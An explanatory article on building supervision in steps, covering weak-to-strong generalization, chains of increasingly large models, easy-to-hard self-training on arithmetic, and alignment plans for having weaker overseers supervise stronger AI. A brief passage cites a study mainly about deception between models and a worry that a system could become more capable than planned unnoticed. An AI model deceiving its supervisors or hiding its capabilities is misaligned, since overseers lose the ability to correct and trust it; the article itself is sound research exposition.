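# Building supervision in steps: chains of intermediate models and problems of rising difficulty

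## What it means to build supervision in steps

Building supervision in steps means training machine-learning models in a series of small stages, each of which supplies the training labels for the next. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as the sum of two numbers, the best move in a chess position, or the better of two replies to a user. People write labels only for the material they can handle, instead of writing all of them as in the simplest arrangement. A model trained on those labels then labels somewhat harder material or supervises a somewhat stronger model, and the model that results becomes the next supervisor.

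Developers build supervision in steps because reliable labels run out as tasks get harder. They steer chat assistants largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which reinforces behaviour that human raters score highly and penalises behaviour they score poorly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Raters could not reliably judge whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. OpenAI's short account of the same work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls people "weak supervisors" of such systems.

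The shortage also occurs in more ordinary cases. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) point out in *Trust Functions* that labels are plentiful for well-studied collections of problems but scarce elsewhere. In mathematics, for instance, researchers have ample labelled training data for the MATH collection but little for the harder AIME competition.

### Two directions for a step

A step can move to a stronger model while keeping the same problems. The less capable model is the teacher (or weak supervisor), and the model that learns from its labels is the student. Burns and colleagues usually trained a small language model on correct labels to make the teacher, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The student can end up more accurate than the teacher instead of copying its mistakes, an outcome called weak-to-strong generalization. This can happen because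 a large model has already learned a great deal from its general training on text, so the labels may only need to indicate which task to perform.

The other direction is towards harder problems for the same model. The initial labels are correct, but they only cover problems easier than the ones that matter. Easy-to-hard generalization occurs when a model trained only on easy problems solves harder ones of the same kind. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) relies on a modest version of this, in which a model that has learned to add *n*-digit numbers sometimes adds numbers of *n* + 1 digits correctly.

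The two directions fail in different ways. A weak teacher's mistakes are concentrated on the examples that are hard for it, and Burns and colleagues consider such errors much harder to deal with than random ones. A model that moves from easy problems to harder ones starts with clean labels but adds its own errors along the way.

A scheme may combine intermediate models with problems of rising difficulty. In the mathematical experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a small teacher model answers problems from a hard collection. A filter that was given correct labels only for an easier collection selects the answers to trust, and a larger student model trains on them. The student can then serve as the teacher for a still larger model.

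### The common loop

Nearly all such schemes run the same loop. Adding longer and longer numbers is a convenient example because anyone can check the sums. Lee and colleagues used a small network with 14 million parameters and wrote every number with its units digit first, so 85513 + 68719 = 154232 became 31558 + 91786 = 232451. Their loop ran as follows.

1. Start from seed data, the reliably labelled and usually easy examples. Here these were 2 million sums of numbers with 1 to 16 digits, all with correct answers, and a first model trained on them.
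2. Label new problems with the current model. It answered 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers, and nobody supplied the right answers. An answer that a model produces and that training then treats as true is a pseudo-label.
3. Filter the pseudo-labels, discarding those that look wrong. One can throw out answers of a suspicious length, or take a majority vote, keeping the answer that most of several models give. Backwards addition turned out not to need this step; multiplication and finding paths through mazes did.
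4. Train on the seed data together with the pseudo-labels gathered so far.
5. Promote the new model to teacher, and go back to labelling, now with 18-digit sums.

A round is one pass of labelling, filtering and training. The difficulty schedule is the rule that sets how much harder the problems become each round, here by one digit. The model reached near-perfect accuracy on sums of up to 100 digits, which takes 84 rounds beyond the seed data at one digit a round. The teacher and student were successive versions of one network. When each model's labels are instead used to train a different, usually larger, model, the sequence of training steps is called a chain. Burns and colleagues tried a chain on chess puzzles.

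In its simplest form, a loop of this sort achieves nothing. If a model labels a whole pool of examples and then retrains on all of them, the new model will perform exactly like the old one, as Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-Training*, a survey of the older literature. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, explain that this happens with simple classifiers because the labels already match the old model's predictions, so training has nothing to correct. They found that the model changed only with regularization, a constraint on the size of its weights, and that the change helped when the data had shifted a little since the last round.

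Each round has to add something the previous model did not have. A larger student brings knowledge from its own general training. A filter removes some of the teacher's mistakes. New problems just past the old difficulty limit make the model extend a rule it has partly learned. Most schemes that work use more than one of these.

### Measuring what a step achieves

The experiments measure a filter by its purity, the share of correct labels among those it keeps. If a model answers 1,000 sums and gets 900 right, its accuracy is 90%. If a filter then keeps 800 answers and 784 are right, its purity is 98%. The filter of Uzunoğlu and colleagues reached a purity of 98% on general-knowledge questions and 95% on chess puzzles, but only 69% on a collection of very hard mathematical problems. Purity doesn't measure how much a filter discards, so a filter that keeps ten easy answers out of a thousand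 can have perfect purity and still give the student almost nothing to learn from.

The second quantity, the performance gap recovered (PGR), measures the student. Burns and colleagues define it from three accuracies: the teacher's, the student's after training on the teacher's labels, and the student's after training on the correct labels (ground truth) instead.

PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on ground truth − teacher)

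A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it learned as well from the weak labels as it would have from correct ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than the teacher, and it can exceed 1.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues' general-knowledge experiments provide an example. The teacher, a model with 1 billion parameters, averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions. A student with 13 billion parameters reached 74.7% after training on a random selection of the teacher's labels, and 81.2% after training on ground truth. The PGR is therefore (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 31.6 / 38.1, or about 0.83.

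This apparent success is misleading because the student scored 73.8% before it saw any of the teacher's labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem with a measure they call recovery, which replaces the teacher's accuracy in the formula with that of the untrained student. The table shows both measures, with the PGR values calculated from their reported accuracies.

| Training of the 13-billion-parameter student | Accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
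|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0% |
| Teacher's labels, random selection | 74.7% | 0.83 | 12.2% |
| Teacher's labels, filtered | 80.9% | 0.99 | 95.9% |
| Ground truth | 81.2% | 1.00 | 100% |

The filter seems to add only a small improvement when measured by PGR, but it accounts for most of the training's gain when measured by recovery. Neither measure is wrong, but a high PGR can reflect a student that was already good before training, so researchers should report the untrained student's score alongside it.

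Researchers still use PGR as a target. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods on a chat dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents built on the company's Claude model then reached 0.97 after five more days. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results vanished in production, so a PGR close to 1 on one dataset does not show that a method works in general.

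### Where the idea comes from

Machine learning researchers used the loop long before large language models existed. It is called self-training, and Amini and colleagues count it among the earliest methods for learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A classifier learns from the labelled set, assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled examples on which its confidence exceeds a threshold, and adds them to the training set. It then retrains and repeats the process until no remaining example passes the threshold. The threshold is hard to set. A low one lets in wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on the classifier's confidence, which may be biased because it rests on so few labelled examples.

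Co-training, a closely related method, uses two models and keeps the examples on which they agree. *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009) traces it to Yarowsky (1995) and to Blum and Mitchell (1998). Filtering by majority vote is essentially the same idea. This earlier work mostly lacked a student far more capable than its teacher, which Burns and colleagues name as the main difference from their own setting.

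People working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, proposed supervising very capable AI in steps. Burns and colleagues, citing two posts from 2018 and 2019 by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describe first aligning a model only slightly beyond human ability, then using it to align a smarter one, and so on. The idea is that a weak overseer that takes a long time over each judgement can keep a check on an agent slightly smarter than itself.

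*Capability amplification* (Christiano 2019, first posted in 2016) works this out more carefully. A policy is any rule that turns inputs into actions, and amplifying it means building a better one by spending far more time and computation, for example by having many copies of the policy answer parts of a question. One policy is reachable from another if a chain of policies connects them and each policy in the chain is no better than the amplified version of the one before it. An obstruction, which would stop such a chain, divides all policies into a lower and an upper group so that no amplification of a lower policy is as good as any policy in the upper group.

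His example of a hard case is a good textbook on general relativity written by many copies of a person who has never studied calculus, each with one day to work. There may not be time for any single copy to understand the subject, so the understanding would have to be spread across all of them. Working in small steps therefore does not guarantee that problems of every difficulty can be solved.

*Bootstrapped Alignment* (Worley, 2021) describes a shorter chain. Developers would build a "weakly" aligned AI, with too little optimisation behind it to cause a catastrophe, and use it to build one designed to be aligned from the start. Worley does not claim the idea is original and does not much like it, and would prefer a guarantee if anyone knew how to get one. Worley also worries that the first system might turn out more capable than planned without anyone noticing.

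Two years later, OpenAI adopted the idea as a plan. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, set the goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and using it to "iteratively align superintelligence". The newsletter *AISN #14* explained that the first such system would align a more capable one, which would then align one more capable still. In this version the model does research as well as supplying labels, which is a much more demanding task. According to *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the plans of DeepMind and Anthropic centre on a similar process. Its author doubts whether companies will spend the resources on it when the time comes.

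### Does each step help, and can anyone tell?

Whether many small steps work better than one large one depends on whether each small step adds more correct signal than error. Kumar and colleagues note that a small shift is easier to handle than a large one, but every shift can introduce error, so more steps may do more damage. They tested this trade-off by classifying photographs of high-school seniors by gender. A classifier trained on pictures from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on that period and 75% accurate on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later pictures raised accuracy on them to 77%, while self-training period by period through the intervening decades raised it to 84%.

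The series did better in that case, where unlabelled pictures were available for every stage. A series can also do worse. Lee and colleagues describe an error avalanche, in which, over repeated rounds, wrong labels produce a worse model, which produces more wrong labels, until accuracy collapses.

It is unclear whether anyone could tell the two cases apart without ground truth. Kumar and colleagues could measure the difference between 77% and 84% because they had the correct labels for the late photographs. Calculating PGR and purity also requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have such labels for tasks that people cannot evaluate. They also acknowledge that they checked their results against ground truth many times while developing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

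Their experiments also give some idea of how much access to ground truth helps. Students often improved early in training and then got worse as they began to fit the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point according to ground truth raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, and by 10 points over stopping at the best point according to the weak labels. A developer without ground truth could not get that gain or measure it.

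One partial substitute is the filter of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, which is trained on problems with known solutions to recognise wrong answers. It worked well on new problems of the same format, but less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Burns and colleagues list estimating a model's error reliably without any labels as a problem for future work.

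## Passing labels through a series of larger models

The models form a chain ordered by size, from M1, the smallest, to Mn, the largest. People provide correct answers only to M1, which trains on them and then labels examples for M2. M2 trains on those labels and labels new examples for M3, and so on up to Mn. Each teacher-to-student step is a link.

The natural baseline is to train Mn directly on M1's labels. Both methods start with the same teacher and end with the same student, so comparing them tests whether the intermediate models raise the student's final accuracy.

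### The chess experiment

Burns and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 with base models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which shared GPT-4's general architecture and training text but came in many sizes. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. In each chess puzzle, the model read the moves of a game so far and had to give the best next move. The first teacher trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers. It then labelled another 50,000 for the next model, using the move it rated most likely as each label. Each chain had two intermediate sizes before its largest model, so the labels passed through three links. Each link used a new set of 50,000 puzzles.

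As the gap between teacher and student grew, accuracy levelled off with a single step but kept rising with the chain. The chain helped the larger students most.

The chain may have helped partly because it did less damage to what the large model already knew. The pretraining text included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, so even a model with no puzzle training could solve some of the puzzles. In some cases, a large student with a much weaker teacher did worse than the same model without any puzzle training.

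The chain helped less on other tasks. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues saw only small improvements on language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a message, and none in reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chat replies a person would prefer.

Burns and colleagues explain the difference by how PGR changed with the size of the gap between teacher and student. In chess, PGR could exceed 0.4 when the two were close in size, but it was near zero for the smallest teachers, so several small steps might do better than one big step. On language tasks, PGR rose with the size of the student and was often above 0.5 for the largest ones. In reward modelling, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2, even for small gaps. They were not surprised that a chain did little where PGR stayed constant or increased with the gap.

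### How PGR adds up over several links

The explanation is easy to check with arithmetic, because the definition of PGR gives the accuracy of each student in turn:

student = teacher + PGR × (student trained on ground truth − teacher)

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose M1 is 40% accurate, and M2, M3 and M4 would reach 50%, 60% and 70% if trained on ground truth. If training M4 directly on M1's labels has a PGR of 0.1, M4 reaches 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 43%. If each model is instead trained on the previous model's labels, with a PGR of 0.5 at each step, M2 reaches 45%, M3 reaches 52.5% and M4 reaches about 61%. The table adds two other cases.

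| PGR of the big step | PGR of each small step | M4 after one big step | M4 after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 43% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 46% | 50.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 58% | 50.5% |

The top row corresponds to chess as Burns and colleagues describe it, and the bottom row is closer to their language tasks. The middle row is a problem for their explanation. PGR does not change with the size of the jump in that row, yet the chain still scores 4.5 points higher than the single big step, because each small step recovers a share of the remaining gap. A PGR that falls as the jump grows therefore makes a chain more useful, but a chain can help without it. The big step would need a PGR of about 0.35, well above the 0.2 of the small steps, to match the chain.

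So a constant PGR cannot explain why the chain did not help in reward modelling. With a PGR of 0.1 at every step, the same illustration gives 43% for the big step and 45.6% for the chain, a gain small enough that a preliminary experiment might miss it. PGR may also have been below 0.1 in the later links. Burns and colleagues measured it with teachers trained on ground truth, whereas an intermediate teacher in a chain is trained on another model's labels, including its mistakes.

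PGR presumably falls at some point as the steps get smaller, which is another reason to doubt that it stays the same at every link. Teacher and student become almost the same model, and retraining a model on its own labels adds little or nothing. If PGR stayed at 0.2 however small the steps, thirty links that each raised the ceiling by one point would bring M4 to 66%, and still finer steps would bring it closer to 70%.

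### Chains that did worse than a direct step

The arithmetic also assumes that only a teacher's accuracy matters to its student. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, tested chains in a setting where this assumption seems to fail. They used Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and a mixture of school and competition mathematics. The original teachers had learned the task by reinforcement learning on 14,800 problems. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions instead of copying the teacher's, and the training rewards each word fragment according to how much more probability the teacher assigns it than the student does.

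With direct transfer, every student with a smaller teacher became more accurate than that teacher. But the peak accuracy of every chain was lower than that of direct transfer from the smallest expert.

| Student size | Best accuracy, direct transfer | Best accuracy, chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Longer chains consistently ended slightly lower than shorter ones, though the exact size of the differences is uncertain because each curve is a single run. This is surprising because the intermediate teachers were more accurate than the small expert they replaced.

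This is close to the middle row of the illustration. The smallest expert's accuracy was probably near 40%, judging by what 0.5-billion-parameter students achieved with other teachers. If so, direct transfer had a PGR of roughly 0.8 for both the 7-billion and 14-billion students. If PGR depended only on accuracies, a chain that passed through a 3-billion model with 60% accuracy would have brought the largest student to about 82%. The student reached only 76.8%, so the later links recovered a much smaller share of the gap than the direct step did.

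Bao and colleagues fitted a formula to their results that puts a number on this effect. With student size *S* and teacher size *T* in billions of parameters, and a teacher no larger than its student, the formula is:

student's error rate = 0.97 × *S*^(−0.30) × *T*^(0.27) × (teacher's error rate)^(0.95)

A larger teacher leads to more student errors than an equally accurate smaller one, because the exponent on teacher size, *T*, is positive. Replacing a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one multiplies the student's errors by about 1.6 through the size term, so the larger teacher must make about 40% fewer errors than the smaller one before the student gains anything. The 3-billion-parameter models in these chains made roughly a third fewer, slightly less than the reduction needed.

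The formula isn't independent evidence, though. Accuracy and size rose together almost perfectly among the original teachers, so Bao and colleagues had to include the chain runs in the fit to separate the two effects. The intermediate teachers also learned by distillation rather than reinforcement learning, unlike the original experts, and some of what the formula attributes to size may be due to that difference.

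Chains have done better in other settings. In chess, where they had helped before, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found in 2026 that even an unfiltered chain of Qwen3 models beat direct labelling by 0.5 to 3.1 points. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which is mainly about deception between models, also found that adding one intermediate model before the final student improved accuracy. However, a more accurate intermediate teacher does not guarantee that a chain will help.

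### What the intermediate model passes on

Labels can contain both something useful and something harmful, and a single accuracy figure does not separate the two. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) designed a task that separates them. They instructed small models to answer questions in the manner of a pirate, then trained stronger models on the answers without telling them to imitate pirates. The stronger models should learn the pirate manner but ignore the small models' factual mistakes. For example, Falcon-7B, one of the small models, credited John Wayne with a starring film role that Paul Newman had played.

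Their chain ran from a small model to GPT-3.5 Turbo and then to GPT-4o mini. For comparison they tried refinement, in which the strong model is given a few of the weak answers as examples, generates better ones and is trained on those. They also tried training on a mixture of weak answers and the strong model's own answers. The mixture stood in for the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, an extra training term that reinforces the student's own predictions even when they contradict the teacher's.

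GPT-4o scored the answers' content and style from 1 to 10 on two sets of 100 questions, one from TruthfulQA and the other from AlpacaEval. The table gives averages of the published scores over the four small teachers.

| Training of GPT-4o mini | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
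| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Mixture of weak and strong answers | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

The chain passed on the pirate style as well as refinement did, or better, but the content of its answers was far worse. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that the intermediate model prevented some of the loss of accuracy but still passed on too much of the corruption. The first teacher still affected the results two links later. On TruthfulQA, content scores averaged 5.3 when the chain started from Gemma and 2.9 when it started from Falcon.

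The task is a hard test for any method that trains on weak answers, because GPT-4o mini already knew the facts and copying could only make it less accurate. In the chess experiment, the first teacher had at least trained on correct moves. But a future chain might be more like the pirate task if its purpose is to convey what people want to a model that already knows more than its teachers. Refinement may not be a complete solution either, since *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a later analysis in a similar mathematical framework, found that it falls short of recovering the behaviour the weak labels were meant to teach.

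### Larger models or repeated training?

When a chain helps, it may be because of the intermediate models' sizes, since each model can correct some of the mistakes of the smaller one before it. Or repeating the training may be enough, with the same large model learning from labels that its previous copy has improved.

EleutherAI's interpretability team tested repetition alone, which it called strong-to-strong training. A Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters first labelled examples to train Llama 3 8B. The trained Llama model then relabelled the same examples, and the team trained a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B on the new labels. The team then repeated the procedure once more. It was reasonable to expect this to work because, if the first student is more accurate than its teacher on the training examples, its labels are better than the ones it learned from. Even a second student that copied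 those labels exactly would then do no worse than the first.

Across 21 language datasets, the repetition did not consistently improve on the original student. The team suggests that ordinary training on the weak labels may already draw out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of such tasks. It also notes that, after many repetitions, the model might drift towards whatever rule it follows most readily, even if that rule is unrelated to the task.

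The result makes it less likely that repetition alone explains the gains from chains, but it could still explain them in chess. EleutherAI tested language tasks, on which Burns and colleagues had gained little from a chain, and reused the same examples, whereas the chess chain used new puzzles at each link.

An older example from image recognition shows that repeated labelling by successive models can work. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a network called EfficientNet-B7 on labelled photographs from ImageNet. B7 then labelled images from a pool of 300 million, and EfficientNet-L2, a network about seven times the size, trained on both these pseudo-labels and the original correct labels. L2 reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 85.5% when it trained on the correct labels alone. It then labelled images for a new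 L2 network, which reached 88.1%. A third L2, which trained with twice as many unlabelled images for each labelled one, reached 88.4%.

Only the first of these links led to a larger model. The 0.5-point gain at the second link came from repeating the process with a better teacher of the same size as the student. In separate tests, Xie and colleagues used the same network design for teacher and student. At each of eight sizes, the student scored about 0.8 points higher than the same network trained on the correct labels alone.

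Their students had help that EleutherAI's did not. They continued to train on correct labels and had to reproduce the teacher's answers under harder conditions. The teacher labelled clean images, while the student saw distorted versions with parts of its network switched off at random (the "noise"). With a pool of 1.3 million unlabelled images, a mid-sized network improved from 83.3% to 83.9% with noise and slipped to 83.2% without it. With 130 million images, the improvement was from 84.0% to 85.1% with noise, but only to 84.3% without it.

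Noisy Student is only a partial precedent. Its students started from random weights, so they had no general knowledge for the labels to draw out. Burns and colleagues cite this and the method's use of correct labels as differences from their own setting.

For chess, Burns and colleagues compared the chain from M1 through M2 and M3 to M4 only with a single step, so the contribution of the intermediate sizes remains unknown. A fairer test would compare the chain with a sequence in which M1 teaches M4, M4 teaches a fresh copy of itself, and that copy teaches another. Both would have three steps, with new puzzles at each one.

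### Choices in building a chain

The experiments offer little support for using many links. Burns and colleagues used three links, and the gains in Xie and colleagues' experiments shrank after the first. In Bao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, even short chains did slightly worse than direct transfer. A developer who has some ground truth could start with one intermediate model and add another only if the final student's accuracy improves.

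The spacing between models is hard to judge because parameter count is a poor guide to how far apart they are. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combined several weak models into a better teacher and tested it on a range of students. When the weak models were copies of GPT-2 and the student was GPT-2 XL or larger, the more accurate teacher did not produce a better student in the tests that went from easy to hard questions. The paper concludes that capability measures this distance better than size does. Without ground truth, a developer would have to estimate capability from the seed data or a related task.

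Each link in the chain can use fresh examples or reuse earlier ones. If M2 trains on M1's labels and then labels the same examples for M3, it may repeat mistakes it has memorised. Fresh examples show what M2 has learned to do in general, which is presumably why Burns and colleagues used them. However, a chain of three links then needs three sets of examples, and where examples are scarce, reuse may be the only option. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reused the same examples at both links of a two-link chain, one of its baselines.

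Fresh inputs are also risky if they differ from what the teacher has seen. In an experiment with a single step, Jeon and colleagues trained the teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted ones, such as blurred or noisy photographs. For 11 of the 19 types of distortion, the student did worse than its teacher. New examples should therefore come from material that the current teacher can handle reasonably well. *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) describes a more selective approach for models that judge video quality. When a student becomes the new teacher, the new training data is concentrated on pairs of videos where it disagrees with a weaker model, meaning that one model rates the two videos very differently and the other cannot tell them apart.

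A student can be trained on too many of its teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, the student should eventually learn to imitate its teacher perfectly. A theoretical study, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), finds that the student's advantage over its teacher depends on an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples. It also cites experiments on language models in which too many examples eventually removed that advantage. In a chain, this limit would apply separately at every link.

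Labels can also be hard or soft. A hard label gives only the teacher's chosen answer, while a soft label gives the probability it assigns to each possible answer. If a teacher assigns an answer a probability of 55%, a soft label passes on that uncertainty, but a hard label drops it, and the next teacher may repeat the answer with more confidence. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for language tasks and hard ones for chess, so their results do not show which type suits a chain better. Xie and colleagues found that both worked well, with soft labels slightly better for images unlike those in the labelled set. They added noise partly because a student could otherwise match the soft labels exactly.

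A third option is for the teacher to rate the student's own attempts, as in on-policy distillation. Bao and colleagues found that first training the student to copy the teacher's written solutions made this later training less effective, and that the harm grew with the capability gap between a weak teacher and a strong student.

The compute needed for a chain depends mainly on how much larger each model is than the one before. The estimates here assume that every model trains on the same number of examples and that compute is proportional to model size. If each model is ten times larger than the last, two intermediate models add only 11% to the compute needed to train the final one. Closer spacing adds more, and training the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters before the 14-billion one would add about 82%. Three rounds with the same large model take three times as much compute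 as one, and Xie and colleagues needed six days on 2,048 processor cores for a single round with their largest network. The models in a chain must also be trained one after another, since none can start until its teacher has finished labelling.

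## Raising the difficulty a little in each round

A developer can also keep one model and make its problems harder. Lee and colleagues tested this on tasks whose difficulty can be measured by a count, such as the number of digits in a sum or characters in a string the model has to copy.

### The procedure

The procedure is the loop already described for addition. In each round, the latest model answers problems slightly harder than any it has trained on, then continues training on the seed data and all the answers so far. Half of its training examples come from the newest set of answers.

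Without that last rule, only about 2% of the training examples in the first round of backwards addition would be new, since the round adds 50,000 new sums to 2 million seed sums. With the rule, half of the examples are new, and the model sees each new sum about 15 times over the round's 1,500 training steps of 1,024 examples each. The other half keeps the correct seed answers in the training data, which Lee and colleagues count among the reasons their models did not collapse.

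The seed sums also had to cover every length. About 90% of the numbers below 10^16 have 16 digits, so numbers picked uniformly at random would almost all have been long. The team therefore chose the number of digits first and then a number of that length.

The model was a six-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It lacked the usual signal that marks each character's position. An answer counted as correct only if every character matched.

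The model also learned to copy and to reverse longer strings of digits without any filter, as it had with backwards addition. On both string tasks, it went from 10 characters to more than 120 in about 100 rounds.

Random sums rarely involve a long run of carries, so a model could score well on them without being able to handle one. Lee and colleagues tested long runs of carries on models that had started from 10-digit sums and trained for ten rounds. With numbers written backwards, accuracy stayed nearly perfect even with 20 carries in a row, but with numbers in the ordinary order it fell to 80%. So even in addition, the number of digits doesn't fully measure difficulty.

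### How accurate the model must be on the next level

The procedure only works if the model can already solve most problems at the next level before it trains on them, because an unfiltered loop has no other source of correct answers. Lee and colleagues found that a model trained on labels for *n*-digit sums was usually less accurate on sums of *n* + 1 digits than those labels had been, so a model that starts a round with mediocre labels will probably produce worse ones for the next.

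Another of their experiments shows roughly how accurate the labels have to be. They trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits, had each one label 11-digit sums, and varied the number of labels from 10,000 to 1 million. For models less than 98% accurate on 11-digit sums, more labels led to lower accuracy on both 11 and 12 digits. The better models showed no clear pattern. They repeated the smaller sets more often, so every model saw the same total number of 11-digit examples during training. The harm therefore came from a greater variety of wrong answers.

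*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026), a mathematical analysis, gives a guarantee for a round that becomes stronger with more questions and more answers per question. The experiment with 11-digit sums suggests that a developer cannot count on this when the labels are unfiltered and the model's accuracy is below some level.

How much the difficulty can safely increase in each round can depend on the format of the answer. When a model writes a sum backwards, each digit depends only on two input digits and a carry. In the ordinary order, the first digit it writes may depend on carries from every digit to the right, so the calculation needed for that digit grows with the length of the numbers. Without filtering, training on ordinary addition began to deteriorate after a few rounds that each added one digit. Once Lee and colleagues discarded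 answers that were noticeably shorter than the longest ones, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

### Taking larger steps over time

A fixed step of one digit becomes unnecessarily cautious. After each round, Lee and colleagues counted how many lengths beyond the training data the model could handle with more than 99% accuracy. For copying and backwards addition, this number grew roughly in line with the number of rounds. They also tried a faster schedule that drew new problems from the whole "safe range", their term for the range from which it is safe to draw them.

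If, for example, a model could always handle numbers 10% longer than those it has trained on, it would go from 16 digits to 100 in about 20 rounds, instead of the 84 needed when adding one digit per round, because the length would grow exponentially. But the evidence for exponential growth is incomplete. In the runs that added one digit per round, the length of the numbers and the number of rounds increased together, so the wider range could be due to either. If it is due to the number of rounds, growth in length would still accelerate, but would be slower than exponential.

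In multiplication, going from 5-by-5-digit to 10-by-10-digit problems took 41 rounds on the slow schedule and 19 on the faster one. The slow schedule used small steps because moving straight from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 problems had worked poorly. To reach 6-by-6, it paired a 6-digit number with a 1-digit number, then with a 2-digit number, and so on, which took six rounds. The next four sizes took seven, eight, nine and ten rounds, and the initial training on correct answers brings the total to 41. Both schedules also used filters, including a vote among five models.

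The faster schedule for addition and copying set the next lengths based on the model's accuracy on test problems with known answers, which a real user would lack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a practical version would need some other signal. A developer who had correct answers at every level could simply train on them.

A developer could keep raising the difficulty as long as the agreement rate, the share of problems on which several separately trained models give the same answer, stays high. But models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In multiplication, most wrong answers were too short, often because the model had skipped a step. Models that skip the same step would agree on a wrong answer.

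A developer could check for this with the seed data, for example by training models on sums of up to 12 digits and testing them on sums of 13 to 16 digits, for which correct answers exist. The test would show how closely agreement tracks accuracy just beyond the training range, though the relationship might change at greater lengths.

The pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that are correct, is a more direct signal. Measuring it requires a way to recognise correct answers, such as a program that checks a path through a maze. The model can also judge its own answers. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, asked a language model for repeated verdicts on each of its solutions to logic puzzles. The verdicts were right more often than chance, and were more accurate when most of them agreed. The researchers used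 them to select training data, but they could also help decide how fast to raise the difficulty.

### Larger models and tasks without a small step

Larger, pretrained models could take bigger steps. Lee and colleagues repeated the backwards-addition experiment with Llama models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which read numbers one character at a time instead of in the usual larger chunks. The 3-billion model generalized better to longer sums than the 1-billion one, and under the faster schedule both needed fewer rounds than the 14-million-parameter network. The Llama models also trained on about a twentieth as many examples per round as the smaller network.

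It is unclear how much of this came from size. The Llama models had already learned from a lot of text, and they kept the position signal that the small network lacked. The comparison also covers only backwards addition, the easiest of the arithmetic tasks.

Some tasks may have no next level that the model can mostly solve. For example, models trained to multiply without written working did poorly on numbers even slightly longer than those in the training data, so they could not produce usable labels for the next round.

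Lee and colleagues made multiplication workable by having the model write out its intermediate steps. For 2719 × 1349, the model first writes 2719 × 9 = 24471. It then adds 2719 × 40 = 108760 to get 133231, and does the same with 300 and 1000 to reach 3667931. (In the actual text, the digits of every number are reversed.) Each extra digit in the second number then adds another line of the same kind, instead of making a single calculation harder.

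Another way to create a small step is to give the model part of the solution. One of two methods in *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) starts the model partway through a teacher's written solution and gradually shortens the part provided. This can turn a single hard problem into a series of easier ones, but it requires an existing solution to that problem.

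### Measuring difficulty outside arithmetic

Most subjects have no measure of difficulty like the number of digits. Some researchers avoid this issue by generating problems whose structure they control. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) used word problems with a known number of reasoning steps. It also used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, as did Qi and colleagues. The model has to work out who is which from what they say, and the puzzles get harder as more people are added.

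Other studies use difficulty ratings assigned by people. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) divides its training data using the five difficulty levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems.

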